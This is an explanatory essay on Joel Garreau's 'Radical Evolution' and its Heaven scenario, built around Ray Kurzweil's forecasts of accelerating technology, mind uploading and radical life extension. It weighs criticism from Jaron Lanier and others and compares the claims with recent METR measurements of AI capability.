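# Joel Garreau's Heaven scenario and his profile of Ray Kurzweil

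## What is the Heaven scenario?

The Heaven Scenario is one of three futures that the American journalist Joel Garreau described in his 2005 book *Radical Evolution* (Doubleday). In this future, technology ends disease, poverty and eventually death, and something grander replaces present humanity within about two generations. Garreau presented the scenario mainly through a profile of the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who expects it to come true.

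Garreau was for many years a reporter and editor at The Washington Post. He had made his name with two books about places, *The Nine Nations of North America* (1981), which divided the continent into nine regional civilisations, and *Edge City* (1991), about the new urban centres growing outside the old downtowns. He was also a longtime member of Global Business Network, which The Garreau Group, his own network of sources, describes as the pioneering scenario-planning organisation. Peter Schwartz, one of the firm's founders, advised the Pentagon and large corporations in the 1990s, according to Elon University's *Schwartz, Peter*. The structure of *Radical Evolution* comes from scenario planning.

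The book is about human nature more than machines. In *Prologue*, Garreau argues that for all of earlier history people aimed technologies such as fire, farming, cities and antibiotics outward, at their environment. Now they have begun to aim technology inward, at their own minds, memories, metabolisms and children. He imagines a girl who is in second grade today coming home from law school fifteen years later and trying to describe her classmates. They remember everything they read, go a week without sleep and message each other silently. They call themselves the Enhanced, and they call her a Natural, because she could have bought the same improvements and chose not to. People who could never afford them are The Rest. Over the holidays she has to write a paper on whether a Natural can give informed consent to anything an Enhanced proposes, even a date. The law assumes that everyone shares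 the same human nature, and Garreau asks whether that will still be true.

Garreau groups the technologies behind the change under the acronym GRIN: genetics, robotics, information technology and nanotechnology. In genetics, he reports that scientists at the University of Pennsylvania had engineered "mighty mice" with necks wider than their heads, and that athletes and coaches were calling to ask for the same treatment. In robotics, the US Army had a working exoskeleton prototype at Berkeley, a suit that let a soldier carry a 180-pound load as if it weighed 4.4 pounds.

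Garreau's example for information technology is in *Chapter 2*, which mostly follows the managers of DARPA, the Pentagon's agency for high-risk research. Researchers at Duke University lined up very fine probes with individual neurons in the motor cortex of an owl monkey named Belle. Computers translated the neurons' signals into commands for two robotic arms, one 600 miles away at MIT, and both arms moved as Belle's own arm would have moved.

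Nanotechnology works at the scale of the nanometre, roughly five carbon atoms in a row. The nanobot, its most important example for the Heaven scenario, was still hypothetical. It would be a robot the size of a blood cell or smaller that might travel through the bloodstream and destroy cancer cells. Garreau treats the four fields as advancing one another, as in the experiment with Belle, which needed neuroscience, computing and robotics at once.

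### The Curve and The Singularity

Garreau calls the exponential growth in the power of technology The Curve, and he models it on computing. His central claim is that information technology doubles in power every 18 months and will go on doing so "for as far as the eye can see", as quoted in *A Prophetic Seer Potentiating Us in the Present* (Thompson, 2007), a theologian's review that cites the book by page.

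If power doubles every 18 months, ten doublings take 15 years and multiply it by 1,024. Twenty take 30 years and multiply it by about a million. Thirty take 45 years and multiply it by 1,073,741,824, or about a billion. Halfway through those 45 years, power has grown about 33,000-fold but is still only 0.003 per cent of its final level. Believers in The Curve therefore think that ordinary intuition about the future fails.

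The outcome also depends heavily on the doubling time. Gordon Moore, the Intel co-founder for whom the trend is named, said the number of components on a chip doubles every 24 months. At that pace, the gain over 45 years is about six million times, well short of a billion.

Garreau extends The Curve far beyond computer chips. Thompson reports Garreau's list of milestones: 400 million years to the first mammals, 30 million to the hominids, 10,000 to permanent settlements, and later 1,800 years from Rome to the Industrial Age, 169 more to the moon and 20 more to the Information Age. This is weaker evidence than the record of computing power, which engineers can measure by counting transistors, because someone has to choose the milestones. Anyone who remembers recent events in more detail than remote ones will tend to choose milestones that get closer together over time.

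The numbers are also somewhat inconsistent. Garreau passes on a claim that the last twenty years are a guide only to the next eight and, "by the same arithmetic", the last fifty only to the next fourteen. The eight-year figure follows if the pace of change doubles every ten years, but at that pace the next ten years would bring more change than the last fifty, so the fourteen-year figure is too long.

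Some of the futurists in the book expect The Curve to lead to The Singularity, the point at which greater-than-human intelligence drives technological change too fast for people to follow. They reason that people will build a machine somewhat more intelligent than themselves. Because designing intelligent machines takes intelligence, that machine will design a better one, and do it faster than its makers could have. The better machine will repeat the step, and the cycle will speed up. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, who appears in a later chapter, reviewed the book in Scientific American's *The Future of Humankind*. He quotes Garreau's summary, in which such an intelligence arrives "before 2030" and improves itself "at such a rate as to exceed comprehension".

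On The Curve, power doubles every 18 months for ever, so growth is enormous but the doubling time never changes. The Singularity requires the doubling time to shrink. Suppose, for illustration, that the first redesign takes two years and every later one takes half as long as the one before. The total time is then 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ and so on, which stays under four years however many redesigns follow. But if each improvement is harder to find than the last, by just as much as the machine looking for it is cleverer, the design time stays at two years and the result is ordinary exponential growth again.

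Garreau got the idea from Vernor Vinge, a computer scientist and science-fiction writer. In *Talk for USENIX'05, April 2005*, Vinge said he first stated it in an opinion piece in the magazine Omni in January 1983. A decade later, in the essay reprinted as *What is the Singularity?*, he wrote that he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. Garreau's "before 2030" matches the end of that range.

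### Three futures

Garreau gives his shortest definition of the Heaven Scenario in the prologue, where he imagines humanity being "rapidly replaced by something far more grand than its motley self" in the next two generations. In Scientific American, Bostrom quotes a fuller definition from the book's summary of the scenario. "Almost unimaginably good things" are happening, including the end of poverty and disease and an increase in "beauty, wisdom, love, truth and peace". On Bostrom's reading, these things happen largely of their own accord.

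These definitions do not describe quite the same future. People much like those alive now could still live in a world without disease or poverty, whereas "replaced" suggests that successors take over. Thompson's account of the chapter combines the two, with people easily living to 150, probably much longer, and perhaps becoming immortal as flesh merges with machine, so that the grander thing is a rebuilt humanity. But in *Chapter 6* Garreau also lists among Heaven's key expected outcomes a belief that one of its critics puts more bluntly, that computers are becoming "autonomous and a successor species". Whether the scenario deserves the name Heaven depends a good deal on which of these two fates for humanity a reader has in mind.

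The Hell Scenario starts from the same technologies and the same Curve, but humanity comes to a catastrophic end within about 25 years. Its spokesman is Bill Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, who argued in Wired magazine in April 2000 that genetics, nanotechnology and robotics would threaten human survival and that scientists should give up some lines of research. *'Radical Evolution' and 'More Than Human'* (Paul, 2005) describes one of his fears, "gray goo," in which tiny self-copying devices built to improve our bodies spread out of control and consume all living things.

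In the Prevail Scenario, the future is open and people shape what technology does to them. Garreau tells it through Jaron Lanier, the computer scientist who gave virtual reality its name. Lanier accepts that some technologies grow exponentially but denies that their effect on human life must follow the same smooth curve, and he would measure progress by how closely people connect with each other. He told Garreau it would be "a profoundly dull and unheroic outcome" if Joy or Kurzweil turned out to be right. Garreau says he reports the three scenarios and tries not to advocate any. He admits, though, that his interest in Prevail may mark him as an optimist, and both Paul and Thompson thought he favoured it.

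Bostrom complained that Garreau had not distinguished his scenarios carefully, and he had a point. Besides Heaven, Hell and Prevail, Garreau describes a Curve Scenario and a Singularity Scenario, and it is unclear whether he means all five as separate possibilities. The most sensible reading is probably that the Curve is a premise Heaven and Hell share, The Singularity is where it may lead, and Heaven and Hell are two possible outcomes beyond it. On this reading, Prevail differs from both in a more basic way, because in it the fate of the species does not follow from the growth of technology.

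### A scenario and a forecast

Scenario planners write several stories about the future, each consistent with what people know today, rather than trying to predict what will happen. A company or a government can then test its plans against each story. The law student's homecoming is a story of this kind, and Garreau says outright that it is not a prediction. He expects the real future to be some combination of all the stories.

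To make the stories usable, he sums up a scenario in a set form, which the box at the end of the Prevail chapter shows:

- *Predetermined elements* are the things that the story treats as already settled. For Prevail the entry reads "Few".
- *Critical uncertainties* are the open questions on which the story turns. Prevail has two: whether the curves of technological change keep accelerating smoothly or can slow, stop or reverse, and whether they will produce an equally smooth curve of change in human culture.
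- *Early warning signs* are events that would suggest that this story is the one coming about. For Prevail they include researchers who voluntarily stop work they think too dangerous, and the discovery that Moore's Law, the repeated doubling of computing power, is no longer a reliable guide.

The early signs vary a lot in quality. An engineer could check whether Moore's Law has ended. One early sign of Heaven that Bostrom mentions is that the phrase "The Singularity" enters common usage, but this could happen without the technology. One sign of Hell is that disasters are already destroying "large chunks of the human race or the biosphere", which is too late to count as an early warning.

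A forecaster, by contrast, commits to a claim that events can prove wrong, usually with a date and sometimes with a probability. Garreau thinks it is dangerous to attach probabilities to scenarios and then ignore the unlikely ones, because the shocks that matter, such as Pearl Harbor, tend to come from those. He calls all scenarios "to some degree faith-based" because they rest on assumptions that nobody can prove, and he sees the exercise largely as a way to bring those assumptions into the open. Planners find such an assumption when someone objects that something can't happen.

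A scenario without a probability can hardly be wrong, and it gives little help to a reader deciding how much of his life to arrange around Heaven. One could follow Garreau's advice about Pearl Harbor and still use probabilities. People insure their houses even though they think a fire is quite unlikely.

Vinge was willing to treat The Singularity as one scenario among several. His 2005 talk listed it third, after one in which hardware and software settle into an equilibrium. Kurzweil, whom Garreau chose to represent Heaven, makes dated forecasts. Ten years after his book, Garreau (2015) wrote in *Stratfor on How Machines Could Affect Human Life* that Heaven and Hell were perfectly legitimate as scenarios, but that many of their advocates presented them as "stone-cold predictions" and saw no alternative. He renamed Heaven the Heaven Prediction and called Kurzweil its "cheerleader-in-chief".

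The profile therefore presents Heaven as both a scenario and a forecast. The scenario only has to be possible, so it can still hold if an event Kurzweil predicted doesn't happen by his date, but the forecast depends on his reasons for thinking that things must go this way and at this speed. Scenarios and forecasts also rest on different attitudes to uncertainty. Garreau says Heaven's underlying assumption is that enough logic and evidence can reliably project human destiny, and someone who believes that doesn't need the other two scenarios.

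## What does Garreau report Kurzweil as claiming?

In *Radical Evolution*, Garreau describes Ray Kurzweil as an inventor who plans to live for a thousand years. Thompson cites pages 89 and 91 of the 2006 paperback for the plan and for three of Kurzweil's inventions: the flatbed scanner, a device that recognises printed characters and a text-to-speech synthesizer. *Odysseans of the Twenty-First Century*, a review by the biologist James Bradley (2007) that also cites the book by page, reports most of the predictions. Garreau gives his subjects' lives about as much space as their opinions, as Bostrom noted in Scientific American. Kurzweil's life is part of the argument, because his inventions are the main reason to listen to forecasts that would otherwise sound like science fiction.

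According to *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025), Kurzweil built a "computer-like device" for a school science fair in 1960, at age twelve, and later programmed IBM mainframes with the help of an uncle at Bell Labs. His name is on dozens of patents. His reading machine for blind people combines the three devices on Thompson's list: a scanner that captures the page, software that recognises the letters and a synthesizer that speaks the words. In *Chasing Immortality*, a long magazine interview, Hamilton (2005) also credits him with the first synthesizer to reproduce the sound of a grand piano.

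Kurzweil's forecasting grew out of this work. In his talk *The Singularity*, given at 53, he said most inventors fail because the market isn't ready for their product. He compared inventing to surfing, where you have to catch the wave at the right time, and began tracking technology trends to improve his timing. Speech recognition software, one of his businesses, cost $5,000 in 1985 and recognized 1,000 words. By 2000 it cost $50 and recognized 100,000. He made a living in that market, so his own money depended on judging the trend correctly.

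That experience is a good reason to believe Kurzweil about the price of computing, but a much weaker reason to believe him about ageing or the mind. He told Hamilton that he could predict what a given amount of computing would cost in 2010, or what it would cost to read one letter of DNA in 2012, but could only guess at Google's share price or the next wireless standard. Cheap DNA sequencing does not by itself cure disease. Bradley points out that objective data for The Curve exist only for information technology, and he wanted Garreau to ask working laboratory scientists how long discoveries and clinical trials take.

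### Machines in the brain

Bradley reports that Kurzweil sees today's brain implants for deafness and Parkinson's disease as precursors of nanobots, billions of which would spread through the brain to improve thinking and create any virtual reality a person wants.

Kurzweil (2001), in *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, describes how this would work. Researchers at the Max Planck Institute had built "neuron transistors" that could detect when a nearby neuron fired, and could also make it fire or stop it from firing. They had used these to control the movements of a living leech. Nanobots with the same ability would sit in the brain's capillaries, close to the connections that carry signals from the eyes, ears and skin. Most of the time they would do nothing. To create virtual reality, they would replace the real signals with artificial ones. They would also intercept commands to the muscles,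 so that a virtual arm moved while the real one stayed still. By communicating wirelessly with one another, they could also create new connections between neurons. A surgeon can put an implant in only a few places, but a patient could swallow nanobots and later command them to leave.

Kurzweil thought the technology mainly still needed to become smaller and cheaper. This makes the problem sound like one of manufacturing, and he overstates how far existing implants have advanced. In *The Singularity* he says that the Parkinson's implant replaces the neurons that the disease destroys, but it actually sends electrical pulses into a small region of the brain to calm faulty signals. Doctors can do that without knowing how the brain stores memories, which an engineer would need to know in order to add them.

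According to Bradley, Kurzweil regards the body as temporary housing for the mind, and thinks the body's ageing will no longer matter once the mind is on longer-lasting material. The procedure in the 2001 essay is to scan every neuron, every connection and the chemical state of each, then recreate the whole arrangement on a computer. Kurzweil estimates that this would take thousands of trillions of bytes, and he calls the result a "mind file". He expects people to copy their minds as they already copy their files when they buy a new computer.

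Kurzweil himself raises the most serious difficulty, which is whether a copy of a person is the same person. If somebody scanned him in his sleep, started up the copy and then told him that nobody needed his old brain any more, he writes, he would conclude that the copy was someone else "because I'm still here". He then imagines surgeons replacing his neurons a few at a time. At every stage he and his friends agree that he is the same person, yet the end result is the same as making a copy and destroying the original. On the other hand, the body constantly replaces its own atoms, and nobody thinks that this kills us. He leaves the question open. It matters a good deal to him because he plans to be alive in a thousand years, and if the copy is another person, he will not survive even though his memories and jokes do.

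### Living long enough to live forever

Kurzweil was 57 when *Radical Evolution* came out, so his own chance of reaching the Heaven Scenario's lifespans of 150 years or more (p. 127) depended on when the technology arrived. He and the physician Terry Grossman had just published a plan, *Fantastic Voyage: Live Long Enough to Live Forever*. It has three stages, which they call bridges, and each only has to keep a person alive until the next is ready.

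Kurzweil told Hamilton that people should begin by using present-day medicine as aggressively as possible. In about fifteen years, biotechnology would let doctors reprogram the body. His example was an experiment on mice in which scientists switched off a gene that tells fat cells to hold on to calories. The mice ate ravenously, stayed slim and lived 20 per cent longer. Nanotechnology would follow in twenty to twenty-five years and rebuild the body at the molecular level. He said that designs already existed for robotic red blood cells, and that replacing a tenth of one's own cells with them would allow a fifteen-minute Olympic sprint without a breath.

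Kurzweil was following the first stage himself. VanZile reports in *Futurist Ray Kurzweil*, an article in a supplement company's magazine, that he took 250 supplements a day and monitored about 50 measures of his health. The programme combines ordinary advice, such as exercising and eating less sugar, with more doubtful advice, such as drinking eight to ten glasses of alkalised water a day. Kurzweil had personal reasons to be thorough, since doctors had diagnosed him with type 2 diabetes in his thirties and his father had died of heart disease at 58.

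Kurzweil thought the programme was working. A set of biochemical tests had put his biological age at 38 when he was 40, and at 40 when he was 56, so he told Hamilton that he had aged only a couple of years in sixteen. He also had no remaining sign of diabetes. These results are weak evidence that he had slowed his ageing, because they come from one man with nobody to compare him to. Supplements can also change the blood chemistry the tests measure without changing how long anyone lives, and type 2 diabetes can go into remission through diet and weight loss alone.

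The plan depends on what people now call longevity escape velocity, the point at which medicine adds at least a year of remaining life expectancy for every year that passes. In *The Singularity* Kurzweil says that life expectancy grew by a few days a year in the eighteenth century, a few weeks a year in the nineteenth and over a hundred days a year by the time of the talk. He expected the gain to pass a full year within ten years. If the rate of progress doubles every decade, as he usually assumes, a gain of 100 days would grow to 200 in ten years and reach 365 only after almost nineteen. To meet his forecast, medicine would have to speed up nearly twice as fast as technology in general. Much of the past gain also came from saving infants and children, which doesn't extend the life expectancy of a man of 53.

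Kurzweil told Hamilton that human beings are not psychologically equipped to live even five hundred years and would fall into "a sort of profound despair". His answer is to expand people's intelligence and capacity for experience along with their lifespan, so the plan for living a thousand years requires machines in the brain as well as medicine.

Heaven also has a route that depends much less on computers. Bradley names the biologist Gregory Stock, who ran a programme on medicine and technology at UCLA, as Heaven's second key spokesman. Stock expects radical enhancement to come first from genetics, through wider use of methods such as in vitro fertilisation and embryo selection. The boldest design in the book is an extra pair of chromosomes, which Thompson describes from pp. 116–117. Doctors would add the pair to an embryo as a standard carrier for sets of genes, and could update the genes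 over time. An off switch would let later generations undo the change. This route could lead to long, healthy lives even if nobody ever copied a mind. But it would be slower, because an enhanced embryo needs twenty years to become an adult, and it would do little for anyone already alive.

### Angels, beauty and love

Kurzweil predicts in Garreau's book that by 2099 there will be beings that match the Christian picture of angels. They will be immortal minds without physical bodies, able to project themselves at will as real or virtual matter (p. 104). Kurzweil's own book *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999) also surveys the world in 2099, along with 2009, 2019 and 2029.

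The angels are mind files. In the 2001 essay, Kurzweil writes that these software-based people will live on the web and project bodies when they want them, as holograms, figures in virtual reality or swarms of nanobots. He promises only "a form of immortality", because data don't last by themselves. Magnetic tapes from a 1970 minicomputer are already hard to read, and an angel would have to keep backups and move to new formats. Fourmilab's *Books by Kurzweil, Ray* finds it "dubious in the extreme" that the beings of 2099, with perhaps 10²⁴ times the mental capacity of a human brain, would still have motives and goals that make sense to people today. It does seem unlikely that we could tell in advance what such minds would want.

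Kurzweil also believes that the change will be a moral and even a religious improvement. He tells Garreau that in evolution we see accelerating intelligence and beauty and "exponentially greater love" (p. 93). In his essay he goes further, arguing that evolution moves towards God without ever arriving, because it moves towards more knowledge, creativity, beauty and love, and people have described God as having all of these without limit.

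Bradley objects that neither Kurzweil nor Garreau explains how moving human minds onto long-lived machines would increase beauty or love. Kurzweil's account of what drives technology strengthens this objection. He says that his forecasts rest on economics and that the spiritual language only describes the result. At his speech recognition company, each slightly more intelligent version sold better than the last, and the company could not even give away versions two generations old. This explains reasonably well why machines become more intelligent, but it gives no reason to expect more love except where love sells.

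Kurzweil's best reply is probably his idea of "experience beamers", people who broadcast what they sense and feel so that others can experience it too. This might well increase sympathy, but the same essay warns that a government or an extremist group could put nanobots in the water supply and use them to influence people's thoughts, so people could use the technology for cruelty just as well. "Exponentially" also describes growth in a quantity, and Kurzweil gives no unit for measuring love, as he does for computing with calculations per second.

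### The acceleration argument

All these dates depend on what Kurzweil calls the law of accelerating returns. In his sense, an evolutionary process uses the products of one stage to build the next, as engineers use today's computers to design tomorrow's chips. His simplest model assumes that the power of computers is proportional to what people know about building them (*V* = *aW*), and that this knowledge grows at a rate proportional to the power available (d*W*/d*t* = *bV*). Together these assumptions give d*W*/d*t* = *abW*, which is exponential growth. When he adds spending on computers that also grows exponentially, the doubling time shrinks. These results depend mostly on the second assumption, which fails if good ideas become harder to find.

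Kurzweil plotted the computing speed per $1,000 for 49 machines from across the twentieth century and found that it doubled every three years from 1910 to 1950, every two years from then until 1966, and every year by the time he wrote. Any one technology eventually reaches its limits, as vacuum tubes did, but each time a new one took over.

Kurzweil then makes a much bolder claim, that the rate of progress in general, not just in computing, doubles about every ten years. In the talk *Kurzweil's Law* (2005), he turned this into a rule of thumb that to think about the next ten years, one should study the last twenty. The prologue gives a sharper version of this rule, in which the last twenty years are a guide to the next eight and the last fifty to the next fourteen. Garreau hedges these figures with "some claim" and "some guess".

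The first of those figures is easy to check. Set today's rate of progress at 1 and let it double every ten years. Adding up the rate over the last twenty years gives (10/ln 2) × (1 − ¼), or 10.8 years' worth of change at today's pace. The next *T* years bring (10/ln 2) × (2^(*T*/10) − 1). The two amounts are equal when 2^(*T*/10) is 1.75, which makes *T* about eight years. Other periods work the same way:

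| Past period | Change it brought, in years at today's pace | Years until the future matches it |
|---|---|---|
| Last 10 years | 7.2 | 5.8 |
| Last 20 years | 10.8 | 8.1 |
| Last 50 years | 14.0 | 9.8 |
| All of the past | 14.4 | 10.0 |

Fifty years therefore give about ten, and no stretch of the past can give fourteen. The fourteen may come from the middle column, since the last fifty years brought fourteen years' worth of change at today's pace. The eight comes from the right-hand column, so if the fourteen does come from the middle one, somebody mixed up two quantities.

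Kurzweil's own figures also overstate progress a little, though the difference hardly matters for his purposes. In his essay, he predicts a century of progress in 25 years and about 20,000 years of progress over the twenty-first century. With smooth doubling every decade, the century of progress takes 30 years and the total is about 14,800 years. Applying the rate reached at the end of each decade to the whole decade gives almost exactly his numbers. For the first 25 years, the sum is 10 × 2 + 10 × 4 + 5 × 8 = 100.

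The 20,000-year figure in the bottom row of the table is a bigger problem. *How Much Progress?*, a blog post from Princeton's centre for technology policy (CITP), worked backwards from it and found that human progress between 1992 and 2002 would have to equal all the progress before 1992. The post concluded that this "just can't be right". Whether the claim is right depends on what progress means, which Kurzweil never specifies. It is quite believable if progress means the number of calculations that computers perform. But the end of disease and death is progress in knowledge or well-being, and by that measure the ten years to 2002 would have had to match fire, farming, writing and antibiotics put together.

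## What reservations does the book raise, and how does Kurzweil answer?

Garreau leaves most of the criticism of Kurzweil to others, above all Jaron Lanier in the chapter *Prevail*, in keeping with his stated aim of reporting the scenarios without advocating any. His own complaint, in the prologue, *The Future of Human Nature*, is partly literary. He writes that Heaven and Hell would both make good summer films but share a plot in which a revolution is coming and nobody can do much about it. He prefers Prevail because people in it struggle and make decisions, which he also thinks is truer to history.

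Despite this preference, Garreau doesn't dismiss Kurzweil. He writes that it would be unnerving to wake up in a world unhinged by greater-than-human intelligence and only then remember that Kurzweil had mentioned it. He gives the same warning about Bill Joy, so he is advising readers to keep both possibilities in mind without endorsing either. By 2015, in his essay for Stratfor, he had less patience with people who treated Heaven as a certainty.

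### Can a curve predict a society?

Garreau's main reservation is that the Heaven and Hell scenarios are both deterministic, in that they assume one can work out human destiny from the growth of technology. His counterexample is the Malthusians, who expected industrial development to end in starvation, but the problem turned out to be obesity. He also suspects that culture lags behind technology. The 1950s brought nuclear missiles, television and Sputnik but were socially dull, and the upheaval came in the 1960s. If he is right, social change comes late and in bursts, and a graph of the technology is a poor guide to when it will happen.

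Lanier had already debated this with Kurzweil in public, five years before the book. Lanier (2000), in *Postscript Re: Ray Kurzweil*, asks whether Kurzweil picks data points that fit the curve he wants. A pessimist could start with Sputnik, continue through Apollo and the space shuttle to the failed Mars missions, and conclude that space exploration was dying out. Lanier also plots a curve from his own childhood. American independence, the Civil War, women's suffrage, the civil rights struggle and gay rights come faster and faster and seem to lead to a moral singularity in about 1969, when he was nine, but it never came.

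Kurzweil (2001), in *One Half of an Argument*, replies that his trends become clearer as he adds more points. He asks whether Lanier really thinks a calculating device from 1901 offers better value than one from 2001. This is a good answer for computing, because no choice of points could hide an improvement that large. Lanier had also mentioned the dinosaurs, which grew bigger until they stopped. Kurzweil says that size only sometimes helps an animal, whereas better value for money always helps a technology. That explains why engineers keep trying to improve their products, but it doesn't guarantee that they will keep succeeding.

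Kurzweil also narrows his claim in this reply. Explaining why transport has stopped improving quickly, he writes that exponential growth applies specifically to "the processing and movement of information". That covers computers, networks and the reading of DNA. It doesn't cover poverty, beauty or love, so the Heaven scenario needs a separate argument that these will follow. The narrower claim is also hard to reconcile with his claim that progress in general doubles every ten years.

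Kurzweil's best argument for a link between the curve and society is about the Arpanet, the forerunner of the internet. In *Response to 'The Singularity Is Always Near'*, he points out that when the network grew from 10,000 nodes to 20,000 in a year, only a few thousand scientists cared. Ten years later it was still doubling every year, but growth from 10 million nodes to 20 million had explosive effects. So a smooth curve can produce a sudden social change. But someone with the node counts could have predicted only the network's size, not whether it would make people better informed or lonelier.

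Lanier thinks that much of what matters cannot be measured. He calls the US Constitution a human operating system, for example, and says nobody can measure how sophisticated it is. He also worries that people make machines look clever by lowering their own standards. When Garreau protested that airline telephone systems could understand what callers said, Lanier answered that callers soon learn which words the system can handle and simplify their speech.

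Kurzweil denies being a determinist. In his 2001 reply he says that the exponential pace will continue, but that no particular story of the twenty-first century is inevitable. He agrees that our destiny is in our hands, although he counts our technology as part of "our hands". The disagreement is therefore narrower than Garreau's three-way contrast suggests. Kurzweil thinks people can choose what they do with the technology, but not how fast it arrives. In the Prevail scenario, they also succeed in slowing changes they think harmful.

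### Why old predictions failed

Garreau also pokes fun at earlier forecasts. In 1950 Popular Mechanics predicted that by 2000 people would hose down their synthetic houses, eat food made from sawdust and commute by family helicopter, though it did foresee that the fax would hurt the telegraph companies. He sorts such failures by cause. Some projects, such as nuclear fusion, were much more complicated than they sounded, and others, such as hotels in orbit, never justified their cost. Newer inventions overtook CB radio, and bad experience put people off nuclear power. He thinks the most important cause is that inventors misunderstand human behaviour, which is why so few offices are paperless.

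According to Garreau, Kurzweil was hurt that anyone would compare his elaborate method with such guesses. He has a point, since Popular Mechanics wasn't extrapolating from fifty years of data. One of Lanier's examples is harder to dismiss. In 1966 Time magazine predicted that by 2000 nobody in America would need to work and every citizen would receive a middle-class income. Lanier says that productivity did keep growing exponentially, as the forecast required. Even so, the conclusion about society was wrong. Kurzweil answered only that one mistaken prediction in Time doesn't discredit all discussion of trends.

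Kurzweil has a better counterexample in the human genome. He writes that in 1985, biochemists who had just spent a year on one ten-thousandth of it heard that the goal was to finish in 15 years. They thought it would take hundreds of years. But if the amount done each year doubles, 82 per cent is done after 13 years, and the work ends during the fourteenth. Scientists published a draft sequence in 2001, roughly on schedule. Kurzweil calls the biochemists' mistake "engineer's pessimism", a phrase he borrowed from a colleague. People who struggle with their field's difficulties every day can fail to see how quickly it is moving. He accuses Lanier of the same mistake.

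This also answers Bradley's complaint that Garreau interviewed too few laboratory scientists. Bradley says most of them do what Thomas Kuhn called "normal science", gathering small pieces of knowledge within an accepted theory. He expects change to build up the same way, in steps almost too small to notice. Kurzweil could reply that laboratory scientists got the genome wrong.

But they were wrong about how long it would take to read the genome, whereas Heaven depends on what doctors can do with it. On that question, Bradley has evidence from mice. When researchers switched off genes with known, vital functions, they often found no visible defect, probably because other genes took over. In other cases, the changes seemed unrelated to the gene's known function. He concludes that, with some exceptions, altering one or a few genes is not yet a safe or realistic way to cure disease or improve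 people. Kurzweil's slim, long-lived mice came from the same kind of experiment, and Bradley's examples suggest that its result was unusually lucky. Still, Bradley thinks human genetic enhancement is eventually inevitable, so he disagrees with the believers in Heaven mostly about the pace.

### The software dispute

The Heaven scenario depends on software as well as fast chips, and Lanier told Garreau that software "doesn't follow Moore's Law". He said in all seriousness that a Windows crash would stop nanobots before they could eat humanity. In *One Half a Manifesto*, Lanier (2000) recalls that his laptop had needed about an hour to index its files ten years earlier, while his new, far more powerful laptop needed all night. Disk capacity had grown faster than the speed of the connections to the disks, and doubling the size of a problem usually more than doubles the work. He also calls software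 "brittle" because it breaks before it bends, and says the problem gets worse as programs grow and accumulate old code.

The dispute matters because a mistake about software would delay Kurzweil's dates much more than an equally large mistake about hardware. If hardware turns out to be a thousand times too weak but doubles in power every year, as he estimated, the delay is ten years, whereas the same shortfall in software that doubles every six years means a delay of sixty.

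The six-year figure is Kurzweil's own estimate. Garreau reports it as the time it takes the value of software to double, but *One Half of an Argument* gives it as the doubling time of programmers' productivity. Kurzweil says there that three or four people could now do in a few months what 25 years earlier had taken a dozen or more people at least a year. If "a few months" means three, the work fell from 12 person-years to about 0.9, which is a fourteenfold gain, or a doubling every six and a half years. This fits his estimate, but the evidence is only his recollection of his own teams.

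His favourite example, speech recognition, gives a different rate. At the prices he quotes, one dollar bought a fifth of a word of vocabulary in 1985 and 2,000 words by about 2000. That 10,000-fold gain is 13.3 doublings in 15 years, or one about every thirteen and a half months.

| Doubling time | Gain over 15 years |
|---|---|
| 6 years (Kurzweil on programmers' productivity) | 5.7 times |
| 18 months (The Curve) | 1,024 times |
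| 13.5 months (speech recognition) | 10,000 times |
| 1 year (Kurzweil on hardware) | 32,768 times |

Most of the gain could have come from hardware. If chips doubled every 18 months and programmers' productivity every six years, together they would give a gain of about 5,800 times, more than half of the total. If chips doubled every year, they could account for all of it. The price could also have fallen without any better programming, because an extra copy of a program costs almost nothing and a company with many more customers can charge each of them less. A vocabulary of 100,000 words also isn't a hundred times as useful as one of 1,000, since people use the common words most of the time. But the calculation leaves out that the newer program could follow continuous speech and needed five minutes of training instead of three hours.

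It makes no difference to someone dictating a letter whether the chips or the code improved, but it matters for the Heaven scenario. Speech recognition relies on statistical methods that improve with more computing power, and many other programs don't. So the question is whether intelligence is more like speech recognition or more like Lanier's laptop.

Lanier called it intellectual laziness to hope that software would evolve itself. He wrote that more than a decade of work on the idea had done nothing to improve software in general. Kurzweil, who bet on speech recognition, replied that "self-organizing" methods, such as neural networks, could produce complicated behaviour that no programmer had written line by line, and without the usual brittleness. He also expected engineers to copy the methods of several hundred regions of the brain. He thought the hardware for human-level intelligence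 would be ready by 2020 and the software by around 2030.

Vernor Vinge gave Garreau a test of whether The Singularity was coming soon. He said it would be a really bad sign if people were "still plunking around with software in 2012 or 2015", and a good sign if large networks learned from experience to coordinate hard tasks reliably, such as air traffic control. By this test the believers were behind schedule, because in 2015 programmers still wrote nearly all software by hand and human controllers still directed aircraft. But in those same years neural networks overtook hand-written methods at recognising speech and images, and engineers later used the same principle to build systems that write programs themselves.

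METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI, measures how far this has gone. Cotra (2026) explains in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that METR rates a task's difficulty by how long a human expert needs for it. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes about half the time. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that time horizons on METR's largely software tasks now double about every 3.6 months. The longest was about an hour in March 2025, and by November 2026 public models reached up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks. A doubling time of 3.6 months is one-twentieth of Kurzweil's six years, although he was measuring how much programmers get done and METR measures what a machine can do without them.

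The exact numbers are uncertain. METR has few very long tasks to test with, and Cotra, who works there, notes that an early 2026 estimate of about 12 hours for one model had a 95 per cent confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares estimates extrapolated from METR's data with figures from inside AI companies. For tasks that models complete 80 per cent of the time, the extrapolated lengths were 33 times what OpenAI found in its own work and 41 times what Google found. Ordinary work is messier than a test, and Naam says the gap is growing.

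Models are also weaker on tasks where nobody can check the answer automatically. METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. However, Kinniment and colleagues find improvement on tasks that are hard to score.

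Kurzweil was therefore right about self-organizing methods and right that software could improve exponentially, though engineers succeeded by training networks on enormous amounts of data, not by copying the brain region by region. Lanier underestimated what such methods could do, but his distinction between what people can and can't measure still describes quite well where the machines are strongest.

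### Who gets into Heaven?

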